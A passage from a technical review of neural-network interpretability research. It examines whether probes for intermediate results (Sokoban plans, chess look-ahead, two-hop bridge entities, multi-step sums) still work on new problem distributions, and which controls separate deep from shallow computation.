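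| Layer changed | Long walk: probe's directions | Long walk: random directions | Long push: probe's directions | Long push: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In some levels, the map of arrows also changed to a new connected route, which suggests that the network built the rest of the plan around the edit.

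The levels were simple and made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on standard levels that are too hard for a greedy approach. Editing the planned box move at a single square changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success. Some of the failures may be sensible, because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have made it push a box into a dead end.

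The result was different for the agent's own moves, although the probe for them was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 72.3% compared with 86.4% for box moves. (F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds.) Editing these moves worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains part of this gap. It found that the plan is stored in individual channels, meaning single entries of each square's vector. Some channels are high where a box will move right, and others where it will move down. Directly editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases for box moves and 53.2% for agent moves. The researchers attribute many of the agent-move failures to moments when the agent was pushing a box, because the agent-move channels have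 no influence then.

The old probes gave some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. As in the XOR example, such a probe could fail on new levels even if the model still represents the plan.

### Is the plan a chain of steps?

The 2025 paper also explains how the plan grows, which the researchers could work out because the layers use the same weights at every square. Some weights connect a channel at one square to the same channel at the next. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive at the square to the right, so these weights raise the "right" channel there too. Other weights continue a route around a corner, and similar weights extend routes backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route stays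 active. When the researchers removed the weights behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

This is deep computation in the sense used here, because each piece of the route depends on a piece the network has already computed. It is also the best-supported example so far, since the evidence comes from the weights as well as from probes and edits. The researchers call their account partial, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

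Researchers agree less on whether to call the process a search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. In the 2024 paper, researchers concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best, because they could not find a value for each plan in the network. The competition between routes described a year later is closer to a search than that conclusion suggests. The disagreement matters little for the transfer test, because in both accounts the network builds the route from earlier pieces.

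### Levels larger than those in training

The training levels were 10×10 squares, including the outer wall, and had four boxes. The agent's convolutional layers can run on a grid of any size, but its final part, which turns their output into a move, requires exactly 100 squares.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced this final part with probes for the agent's next move. They applied the probes to every square and combined the results using a few weights, fitted on standard levels to match the original output. They then ran the unchanged layers with this replacement on levels people had designed for human players.

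| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 squares in both directions | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 in one direction | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 in both directions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training levels. Solving a level takes a long series of correct moves, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable, so lucky guesses can't explain 64 solutions. In the solved levels, both the layers and the probes must have worked at the new size.

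The failures are much harder to interpret. On standard levels of medium difficulty, the replacement agreed with the original output only 77.9% of the time, so an unsolved large level could mean that the layers contained no good plan or that the probes picked the wrong move. The larger levels may also be harder for reasons other than size. The result on large levels is best compared with the 45% at the familiar size, which used the same replacement and similar sources of levels, rather than with the 76.6% that the complete agent achieved on medium levels.

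These probes also differ from the ones that read the plan because they detect the agent's next move, which is its output. That makes them closer to a new final layer than to a probe for an intermediate result. The number of solved levels shows that the layers still produce useful moves on a larger board, but not how accurately the old probe for box moves would read the plan there.

Bush and colleagues applied their plan probes to unusual levels, but on boards of the usual size. The table shows what each experiment changed and what it kept the same.

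| New problem | Network | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or six boxes | Unchanged | Plan probe, unchanged | Connected routes in the examples shown |
| No agent on the board | Unchanged | Plan probe, unchanged | Connected routes in the examples shown, some of which later vanish |
| Larger levels made for people | Layers unchanged, final part replaced | Next-move probes, unchanged | 64 of 484 solved when both sides exceed 10 |
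| Larger zigzag levels | Layers unchanged, final part replaced | Next-move probes, unchanged | Solved up to 15×15, never from 16×16 |
| One 40×40 level | Some weights multiplied by 1.4 | No plan probe needed | Solved |

The probe learned from what the agent later did, but in the levels without an agent there are no later moves. If the probe had only found signs of the next few moves, it should detect nothing there. It still produces connected routes, which suggests that it reads something the network computes from the boxes and targets alone. However, these are selected examples without a score, so we can't tell how often it works.

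The zigzag levels are a cleaner test of length because they are easy to understand and the boxes only have to travel a long way through a series of lanes. In the larger levels, the agent pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route, no matter how many extra thinking steps it had. It is unclear why the network stops working at 16×16 if it extends a route by the same rule at every square.

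On the 40×40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the weights that extend a route by 1.4, which let the network keep longer routes stable. The original network may have the right rule but lose the signal over long distances. If a probe failed on such a level, it would correctly show that the complete plan was missing, but not that the network had learned only shallow rules for small boards. The evidence for this explanation comes from one level and an altered network, so it is still a hypothesis for the zigzags.

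### Chess: positions where a quick guess fails

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network considers future moves when it does so.

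In many positions, the network could find the best move without looking ahead. If the opponent has left a queen undefended, the rule "take the most valuable piece" gives the right move. A probe that predicts the next few moves may be relying on the same simple cues. The researchers therefore selected tactical puzzles that the network solved, that had one clearly best line of play, and that were hard to judge without considering later moves.

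The smothered mate, a well-known trick, shows what makes a puzzle suitable. White moves the queen next to the black king, where a rook has to take it. The rook now blocks the king's last escape square, and a white knight gives checkmate. The first move gives away the queen, so it would be terrible without the knight's move that follows.

Simple rules about the value of pieces can't solve such a puzzle, but other kinds of shallow computation can. A network that has seen thousands of smothered mates may recognise the pattern and recall the first move. Discarding every puzzle that a much weaker player also solves would help rule this out, but a strong network may solve the remaining puzzles because it has learned more patterns. The test therefore needs evidence from inside the network as well as this selection of puzzles.

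Jenner and colleagues present three kinds of evidence. First, they patched the network's internal state at individual squares and found that the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Second, some attention heads pass information between the squares of earlier and later moves. Setting just one of these attention weights to zero made the correct first move much less likely. Third, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

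The 92% score is the weakest of the three as evidence of look-ahead, because the network could produce the whole line at once by recognising a familiar pattern. The score also covers only the selected kind of puzzle, so it doesn't measure transfer. The patching result is more convincing because it shows that the first move depends on the information the network stores at the square of a later move. But the researchers don't know what algorithm produces this dependence, and they tested only one line of play at a time. They also note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

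Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it uses similar mechanisms for different distances. Longer lines are the closest thing in chess to a size shift, since the board always has 64 squares. Cruz also found signs that the network processes more than one possible line. However, the results varied greatly with the position, so a finding from one type of puzzle may not hold for another.

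The network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden, and concludes that learned priors override it. If a probe still reads the right continuation on a new kind of puzzle while the network plays the wrong move, the probe may be right about the computation, and the mistake could come from a later step.

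Sokoban researchers choose levels in a similar way. The standard collection grades difficulty by whether trained DRC agents can solve a level, and its hard levels are those still unsolved after successively better agents have tried them. This filtering removes levels that a typical agent can solve with its usual tricks, but it also leaves fewer solved levels on which a probe's failure would be informative.

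The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Look-ahead on tactical puzzles is evidence that the network can compute this way, but it may not do so in quiet positions, where general knowledge of good squares is enough. Even a perfect probe could therefore fail to transfer from hard puzzles to ordinary positions, because the network may not compute the intermediate result where it isn't needed.

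### Why Sokoban suits the test better than language

Testing a probe on larger puzzles is easier with the Sokoban agents because their layers apply the same weights at every square. A probe that reads a single square can run unchanged on a board with four times as many squares. In a language model, the researcher first has to find the right token and layer for the longer problem. Leela lacks the Sokoban agents' advantage because it is a transformer built for 64 squares.

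Recurrence lets a DRC agent go through its layers again without producing any output, so it can do more computation for a longer route. Since each tick uses the same layers, one probe can follow the plan as it grows. A standard language model normally has to write a token before it can reuse its layers, which makes it harder to separate internal computation from written reasoning.

It is also easier to say in advance what a probe should find in Sokoban than in a word problem, which has no board to map the solution onto. A Sokoban plan can be mapped onto the squares of the board, and the agent's later moves provide the labels.

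These conveniences come from a design that suits the puzzle. A network that treats all squares alike and passes information between neighbouring squares is well prepared to extend a route one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent has 1.29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the language models in most of the arithmetic experiments. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

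## Two-hop facts: computed inside the model, yet failing on new facts

Unlike the Sokoban agents, an ordinary transformer uses each layer only once before it outputs a token. This causes a problem when a question needs two facts from memory, because the model has to look up the second fact in later layers than the first.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Barack's wife was born in". To answer "1964", a model has to combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964". This is called a two-hop question. Michelle is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. She is an intermediate result, like the country that Qwen2.5-7B recalled on the way to a capital.

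A pretrained language model's training data may have included the combined fact, so a right answer doesn't show that the model computed "Michelle" as an intermediate step. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. Most later experiments on this question reuse that design, though the models themselves are now of historical interest.

### A long delay before the model combines facts

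The invented world had 2,000 entities. Each was linked to 20 others by relations such as "wife", which gave 40,000 single facts. The researchers divided these into two groups:

- **Combined facts** (95%) could also appear as parts of two-hop training examples.
- **Isolated facts** (5%) appeared in training only on their own.

In one typical run, the eight-layer model trained on all the single facts and on about 274,000 two-hop examples made from combined facts. Wang and colleagues then tested it on new pairs of combined facts and on pairs of isolated facts. The test questions had the same layout and number of steps as the training examples, so there was no format or size shift. They differed only in which facts the model had to combine.

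The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it never got more than 9.2% of the new pairs of combined facts right. It became almost perfect on them only after roughly 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On pairs of isolated facts, the model did not improve even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. Memorising everything in this run requires storing about 314,000 items, while combining facts requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training gradually favours the solution that stores less, partly because of weight decay, which penalises large weights. Two results support this explanation. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, and so did a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts, whereas more data at the same ratio did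 not.

The same kind of model did better on comparisons, such as which of two people is older. The single facts gave the values of 20 attributes for 1,000 entities, and 10% of these facts were isolated. The model again needed long training, but it then compared isolated facts correctly too, so it could apply a rule to facts it had never used that way.

### Where the model looks up each fact

To find out why composition failed, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching. In the trained model, a question such as "Barack, wife, born in" went through these stages:

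1. At "wife", the lower layers look up the first fact. The state there after layer 5 holds Michelle.
2. At "born in", the state after layer 5 still holds the relation "born in".
3. At "born in", layers 6 to 8 combine this relation with Michelle, look up the second fact and output 1964.

The lens found the bridge entity at the first relation throughout the long delay. But when the model had just fitted its training data, patching that state hardly affected the answer. The effect grew strongly as the model learned to answer new questions. The researchers infer that the model first memorised a direct link from each training question to its answer, and only later came to use the bridge entity. A probe for Michelle would have worked before and after this change.

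The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so the second fact has to be stored there too. Training forces the model to do this for facts that come second in a two-hop example. Isolated facts never appear in that position, so the model can answer questions about them from the lower layers, and training doesn't require a copy higher up. Wang and colleagues checked the model's states for pairs of isolated facts and found the correct bridge entity and relation after layer 5, so the first half of the computation had worked, but the second lookup failed.

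Comparison avoids the problem because neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers retrieve both ages, each at that person's position, and the upper layers only compare them. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it stores isolated facts in the same place as the others.

A network can therefore compute a real intermediate result and still fail on a new distribution. The model scores zero on isolated facts, but patching shows that it goes through the bridge entity for combined facts, so its failure on the isolated facts doesn't mean that it memorised its answers for the combined ones.

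### Isolated facts work in first place but not in second

Wang and colleagues tested only pairs in which both facts were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested mixed pairs, which show where the model fails. They found three stages of training. The table gives the share of bridge entities the logit lens could read after layer 5 and whether the model could answer new questions.

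| Stage | Bridge readable, from a combined fact | Two combined facts | Bridge readable, from an isolated fact | Isolated fact first, combined fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memorisation | 92.1% | Fails | 67.7% | Fails |
| 2. New pairs of combined facts | 98.8% | Succeeds | 81.3% | Fails |
| 3. Isolated facts in first place | 99.9% | Succeeds | 99.8% | Succeeds |

The model failed at every stage on questions that needed an isolated fact as the second hop, as the layer-based explanation predicts. Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by removing certain facts from the second hop of the training examples while still using them in the first. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as the second hop, but its other answers were unaffected.

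The bridge entity was readable in 92.1% of cases when the model could not yet answer new questions. This is because a token can't attend to later tokens, so the state at "wife" is identical in the single fact "Barack's wife" and in the two-hop question. Training on single facts teaches the model to output Michelle at that point. A probe can therefore read Michelle there whether or not the model uses her for a second lookup.

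Ye and colleagues therefore used a stricter form of patching. They took the state that should hold Michelle and inserted it into a different question, for example one about the employer of someone's teacher. If the second lookup treats the state as "Michelle", the model should output Michelle's employer, which answers neither original question. This worked mainly at the first relation's token in the middle layers, and almost never during the memorisation stage.

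Ye and colleagues also found that the states for the same bridge entity became more alike across questions as the model improved. States from combined facts converged first. Those from isolated facts converged with them later, just as the model learned to use isolated facts for the first hop. In larger models and on three-hop questions, however, the states converged well before the answers improved. They conclude that a consistent representation is necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to learn the second lookup.

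*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of hops in a chain, while the amount of training data it needs grows exponentially.

### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that lower and upper layers store different facts, making them share weights should fix it. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers identical to the first four. The model then learned to combine isolated facts too, though much more slowly than combined ones.

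Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, confirmed this with a four-layer model that ran through its layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, it failed completely on isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, recovered the bridge entity on isolated facts but never the answer. Extra passes at test time let models solve chains with more hops than any in their training data, although too many passes made the answers worse.

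*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what the upper layers fail to learn. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. Consistent with this, a linear map predicted the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of tokens. Performance on the failing questions improved substantially, although this training contained no two-hop examples.

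They also shared weights between the lower four and upper four layers and repeated the experiment with sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table shows the results for their GPT-style models.

| Facts in the question | Separate layers | Shared layers, invented facts | Shared layers, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | Solved | 100% | 100% |
| First isolated | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
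| Second isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Sharing layers isn't always enough. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which the isolated facts concerned 500 entities that never appeared in two-hop training examples. After the first pass, the looped model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1. But it correctly answered only 8.3% of the questions about isolated facts, compared with 71.1% of new questions about combined facts.

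Both facts were available to the second pass, so something else had to be wrong. Fu and colleagues suspected that the state holding the bridge entity looked too different from the vector for that entity's token, which is what the layers receive when the entity appears in the text. Without any retraining, they changed the state between the two passes:

new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · token vector of the top-ranked entity

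Accuracy on isolated facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9% at α = 0.1 and was close to 100% at about α = 0.5. The change adds no outside information about the answer, because the model's own state determines which entity ranks first. The original model had therefore found the bridge entity and stored the second fact, but it could not use its own representation of the bridge entity, even though a probe could read it. DiscoLoop, which builds a similar correction into the model, reached almost perfect accuracy on both kinds of fact.

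A model that succeeds on isolated facts may still not have learned a fully general procedure. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took such models, which shared weights between layers, and taught them 2,000 new facts after their original training. The models could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they recovered the right bridge entity but failed to answer unless they received much more training.

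He and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they gave a model extra two-hop examples that used the isolated facts only as the second hop. The model's accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, as in grokking, but the lens found no correct bridge entity behind the answers. They call this "fake grokking". The lens might have missed a bridge entity held in another form, but the model also failed to combine newly taught facts with old ones. In this case, the missing bridge entity was a better guide to later transfer than the model's accuracy.

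### Changing the data instead of the model

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the ordinary transformer's design, which can't share memory between layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) shows that the design is only part of the explanation. Venuto and Venuto used an ordinary eight-layer model and a smaller set of facts, and added a second version of each individual fact to the training data. This version contains a placeholder token that puts the fact's relation in the same input position as the second relation of a two-hop question.

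The model then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly, although it had still never encountered one in a two-hop example. Three further runs show what it needed:

- With the new version only for isolated facts, it failed on them.
- With the new version for all combined facts but only some isolated ones, it succeeded partially.
- With the new version for all facts but no two-hop examples, it could not even combine the combined facts.

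Venuto and Venuto suggest that the combined facts link the new version to the two-hop examples, and that the isolated facts benefit because they share this version. The accuracies alone can't confirm this hypothesis about the model's internal computation. It isn't obvious why the new version should make the model store a fact in its upper layers, since the lower layers already receive enough information to produce the answer. Still, the result shows that the same architecture can pass or fail on isolated facts depending on how it learned the individual facts. The experiments covered only two-hop questions and used only synthetic data.

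### Sums in a fixed or shuffled order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that training data can also determine whether a model computes in steps. They trained 12-layer transformers on problems such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", where the model had to give c without writing out any intermediate results. All calculations were modulo 23, and the training problems had one to five steps.

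In the first experiment, the equations always came in the order a person would solve them. The model solved all the five-step problems, 99% of the six-step problems and nearly 90% of the seven-step problems. The test problems did not begin with the same calculations as training problems, so the model could not have memorised their intermediate results.

Patching indicated that this model really worked through the steps. When the researchers changed a number in the first equation, its effect moved to later equations in later layers. They also compared two changes to the problem above, in which d is 15:

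- "a=4+1, d=a+10" changes the numbers but leaves d at 15.
- "a=4+1, d=a+4" changes d to 9.

If the model carries only d forward, patching the third equation should matter much less after the first change, and they found that it did. They also limited how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to their own equation, but accuracy recovered quickly once they could also attend to the previous one. These results are good evidence of deep computation.

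In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations and trained a new model. It solved only about 40% of the five-step problems. Its errors depended mainly on how many equations subtract a variable, as in "b=3−a". The table shows its accuracy on shuffled problems.

| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% |
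| 2 | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | – | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | – | – | 2% |

The researchers' explanation is that the model adds up all the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct whatever order the equations come in. If the middle equation is "b=3−a" instead, the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted, but the signs in front of them don't show this. Adding the signed numbers is shallow computation because the model can do it in parallel, without computing a or b.

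The shortcut also accounts for most of the model's correct answers. A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems contain no such equation. The model solves 90% of these, which contributes 28 of the 37 percentage points it scores on randomly ordered problems. As a control, Lin and colleagues checked the model trained on the fixed order, and its accuracy hardly depended on subtracted variables, even with seven steps.

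The shallow model was less sensitive than the other to the order of the equations. It scored 43% on five-step problems in forward order, 38% in reverse order and 37% in random order. The model with the fixed order would probably fail on shuffled problems, even though it computes each step, because it never had to find out which equation defines a variable. It was always the previous one. Lin and colleagues count this reliance on the fixed order as a shortcut too, but in the sense used here the model's computation is deep, although it works only on a narrow range of problems.

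The claim that shuffled data always leads to a shallow solution is less certain. Wang and colleagues' models also seemed to have only memorised their examples until they had trained for far longer. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with more data and with other models, but this doesn't rule out a similar change later in training.

They also looked for the weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o, which had to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them, which is hard to explain if it works through the steps one by one. But these tests covered only the models' answers. A large model could still work through the steps and make more mistakes when it subtracts a variable. Testing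 this possibility would require the kind of patching that Lin and colleagues used on their small model.

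## What success and failure of the test can show

Lin and colleagues could tell deep from shallow computation in their small model because they changed the problems and also patched the model's states. Few studies that train a probe do both. The table compares the main experiments. A dash means the researchers did not test the probe on a new kind of problem.

| Study | What the probe read | What changed for the probe | Did the model solve the new problems? | Same probe? | Did an intervention test use? |
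|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the next digit will be right | Format: bare sums to word problems | About half, by selection | Yes | No |
| Levy and Geva | Digits of a number | Format: numerals to number words | No calculation needed | Yes | On numerals only |
| Merin | A digit copied from the question | Format: new question templates | About 23% (Ouro-1.4B) | Yes | Not for this digit |
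| Bush and colleagues | Planned moves in Sokoban | More boxes, or no agent | Not reported | Yes | On other levels |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Next move in Sokoban | Size: larger boards | 13% if both sides exceed 10 | Yes | On standard levels, for the plan |
| Kudo and colleagues | Sub-answers | Only the equations | Nearly all, with written steps | New for each problem type | Yes |
| Yu | Result of each step | Number of steps, order of equations | Rarely (trained model) | Not stated | No |
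| Järviniemi | A trigger condition | The model's training, not the problems | Behaviour trained away | Mostly new | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Bridge entity | Facts: combined to isolated | No | Logit lens, no training | On combined facts |
| Brauer and colleagues | Hidden values in filler | The task | Yes, by selection | Logit lens, no training | Yes |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | Order and parity of objects | Nothing | Up to about the training length | – | Yes |
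| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Othello board | Nothing | Yes, after an unseen opening | – | Yes, even on impossible boards |
| Jenner and colleagues | Chess move two turns ahead | Nothing | Yes, by selection | – | Yes |

Five of these studies applied a trained probe, unchanged, to a different kind of problem, but none measured how well a probe for a calculated intermediate result carries over. Sun and colleagues' detectors predict whether an answer will be right, which isn't an intermediate result. Levy and Geva used number words and Merin used copied digits, neither of which requires calculation. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes for larger boards read the agent's next move, which is its output. Bush and colleagues come closest because their probes read a plan, but they show only selected examples and report no score.

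The other studies either came close to a transfer test or did not run one. Kudo and colleagues tested their probes on unseen equations in a familiar layout. They also tried problems such as "a = 2 + 3, b = 1 + a", where the model could compute the sub-answer as it reads. Before the reasoning, the sub-answer was about as hard to read in this order as in the other (49% against 51%). But they trained new probes for this order, which can show only that the sub-answer is readable in both orders, not that it has the same form in both. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, as did Brauer and colleagues. This method is not trained on example problems, so there is no training set to transfer from.

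No experiment in the table combines one unchanged probe for an intermediate result, larger problems that the model still solves, and patching on those same problems.

### When a success misleads

The new problems may keep the correlation that the probe relied on, as the apple problem did. Breaking the correlation helps, but reversing it is better, because the two explanations then predict opposite results. A truth probe, for example, might really detect how likely a statement is to appear in text. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one researcher recommended testing with negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". True negated statements tend to be less likely than false ones, with a correlation between truth and likelihood of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. A probe that detects likelihood should therefore do worse than guessing on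 these statements, yet truth probes often still worked on LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

If no such reversal is possible, a researcher can train a second probe on the suspected correlates alone and test it on the same new problems. If the second probe also passes, the original probe's success is not evidence that the model computed anything.

A probe can also succeed by doing part of the computation itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check for this, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could only learn them by identifying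 each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit this by randomly switching off some of a network's inputs during training, did not reliably help. The control also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the word is easier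 to identify from that layer. A researcher who picks a layer for a transfer test by accuracy alone could be misled in the same way.

Later work disputes what random labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most frequent tag for any word it hasn't seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a high score on random labels can only come from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the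 internal states. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

The objection about memorising matters for arithmetic. Suppose a researcher gives every pair of digits a random label and, like Kudo and colleagues, keeps the training and test equations separate. No probe can predict a random label for a pair it hasn't seen, so every probe scores at chance on the control and looks selective, even one that adds up copies of the digits itself. A better control is a real function of the same inputs that the model has no reason to compute, such as the difference when the problem needs the sum. The unneeded remainder in the two-task experiment of Lepori and colleagues served this purpose, as do Merin's copy ceiling and operation swap.

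Control tasks also have to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a state from a chain of thought will succeed. Since patches from early positions succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

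### Readable values that the model doesn't use

A probe can read the correct value from a model even if the model doesn't use that value to reach its answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that predate today's language models and were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. Guessing the tense of new sentences would be right 50% of the time, but probes read it from one model trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

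Much of this information came from the word vectors, which contained it before the models learned the task. In a related experiment, the accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61% when the same design started from random word vectors. A transfer test would probably not have exposed the problem, because the vector for "walked" is the same in every format, and a probe for tense that relies on it should transfer well.

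Merin found a probe that transferred to a number the model had no reason to use. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe, trained on numbers that a problem needs, also read the number in an added, irrelevant sentence with 78% to 97% accuracy.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a 2018 transformer that predicts words in a text, uses the information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's state, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common value. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

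| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could accurately detect the start of a phrase, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property. Removing many directions also destroys other information, so the damage must be compared with that from removing the same number of random directions. For grammatical relations between words, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of that damage can't be attributed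 to the loss of grammatical information.

A finding of "unused" applies only to the part of the model and the inputs tested. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy slightly more than the random control did. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have processed this information. Removal can also be too blunt. In Lepori and colleagues' two-task model, disabling the weights behind each value revealed that the tasks shared one computation and kept others separate, but erasing what linear probes could read did not.

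The best control for a transfer test is to patch the intermediate value on the new problems. A model that uses b on bare sums might solve a word problem without using b, even if a probe can read b there.

### When a failure misleads

When a probe fails to transfer, the simplest explanation is that the model can't solve the new problems. The researcher should check the model's answers before training any probe, and score the probe separately on problems the model solves and problems it doesn't. Yu's trained model, for example, solved few of the reversed problems, so a probe's failure on them isn't evidence of how the model solves the original ones. The difficulty came from answering directly rather than from the reversed format, since Yu found that three ordinary Qwen2.5 models solved nearly all the problems in every format when they could write out the steps.

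Longer inputs raise the same difficulty in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, which it calls less surprising because language models themselves often do worse on such inputs. In a size shift, the researcher can separate the effect of length from that of the number of steps by adding irrelevant text to short problems. If the probe also fails on these, the extra steps are not the cause.

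If the probe fails on new problems that the model solves, the model may represent the value in other directions or at other positions. Training new probes on these problems tests for this, and should include neighbouring layers and tokens. For example, when Hong and colleagues' probe for misleading hints did worse on long reasoning, a new probe recovered most of the loss. If new probes also fail, minimal pairs can show whether the value is present in a form that ordinary probes miss.

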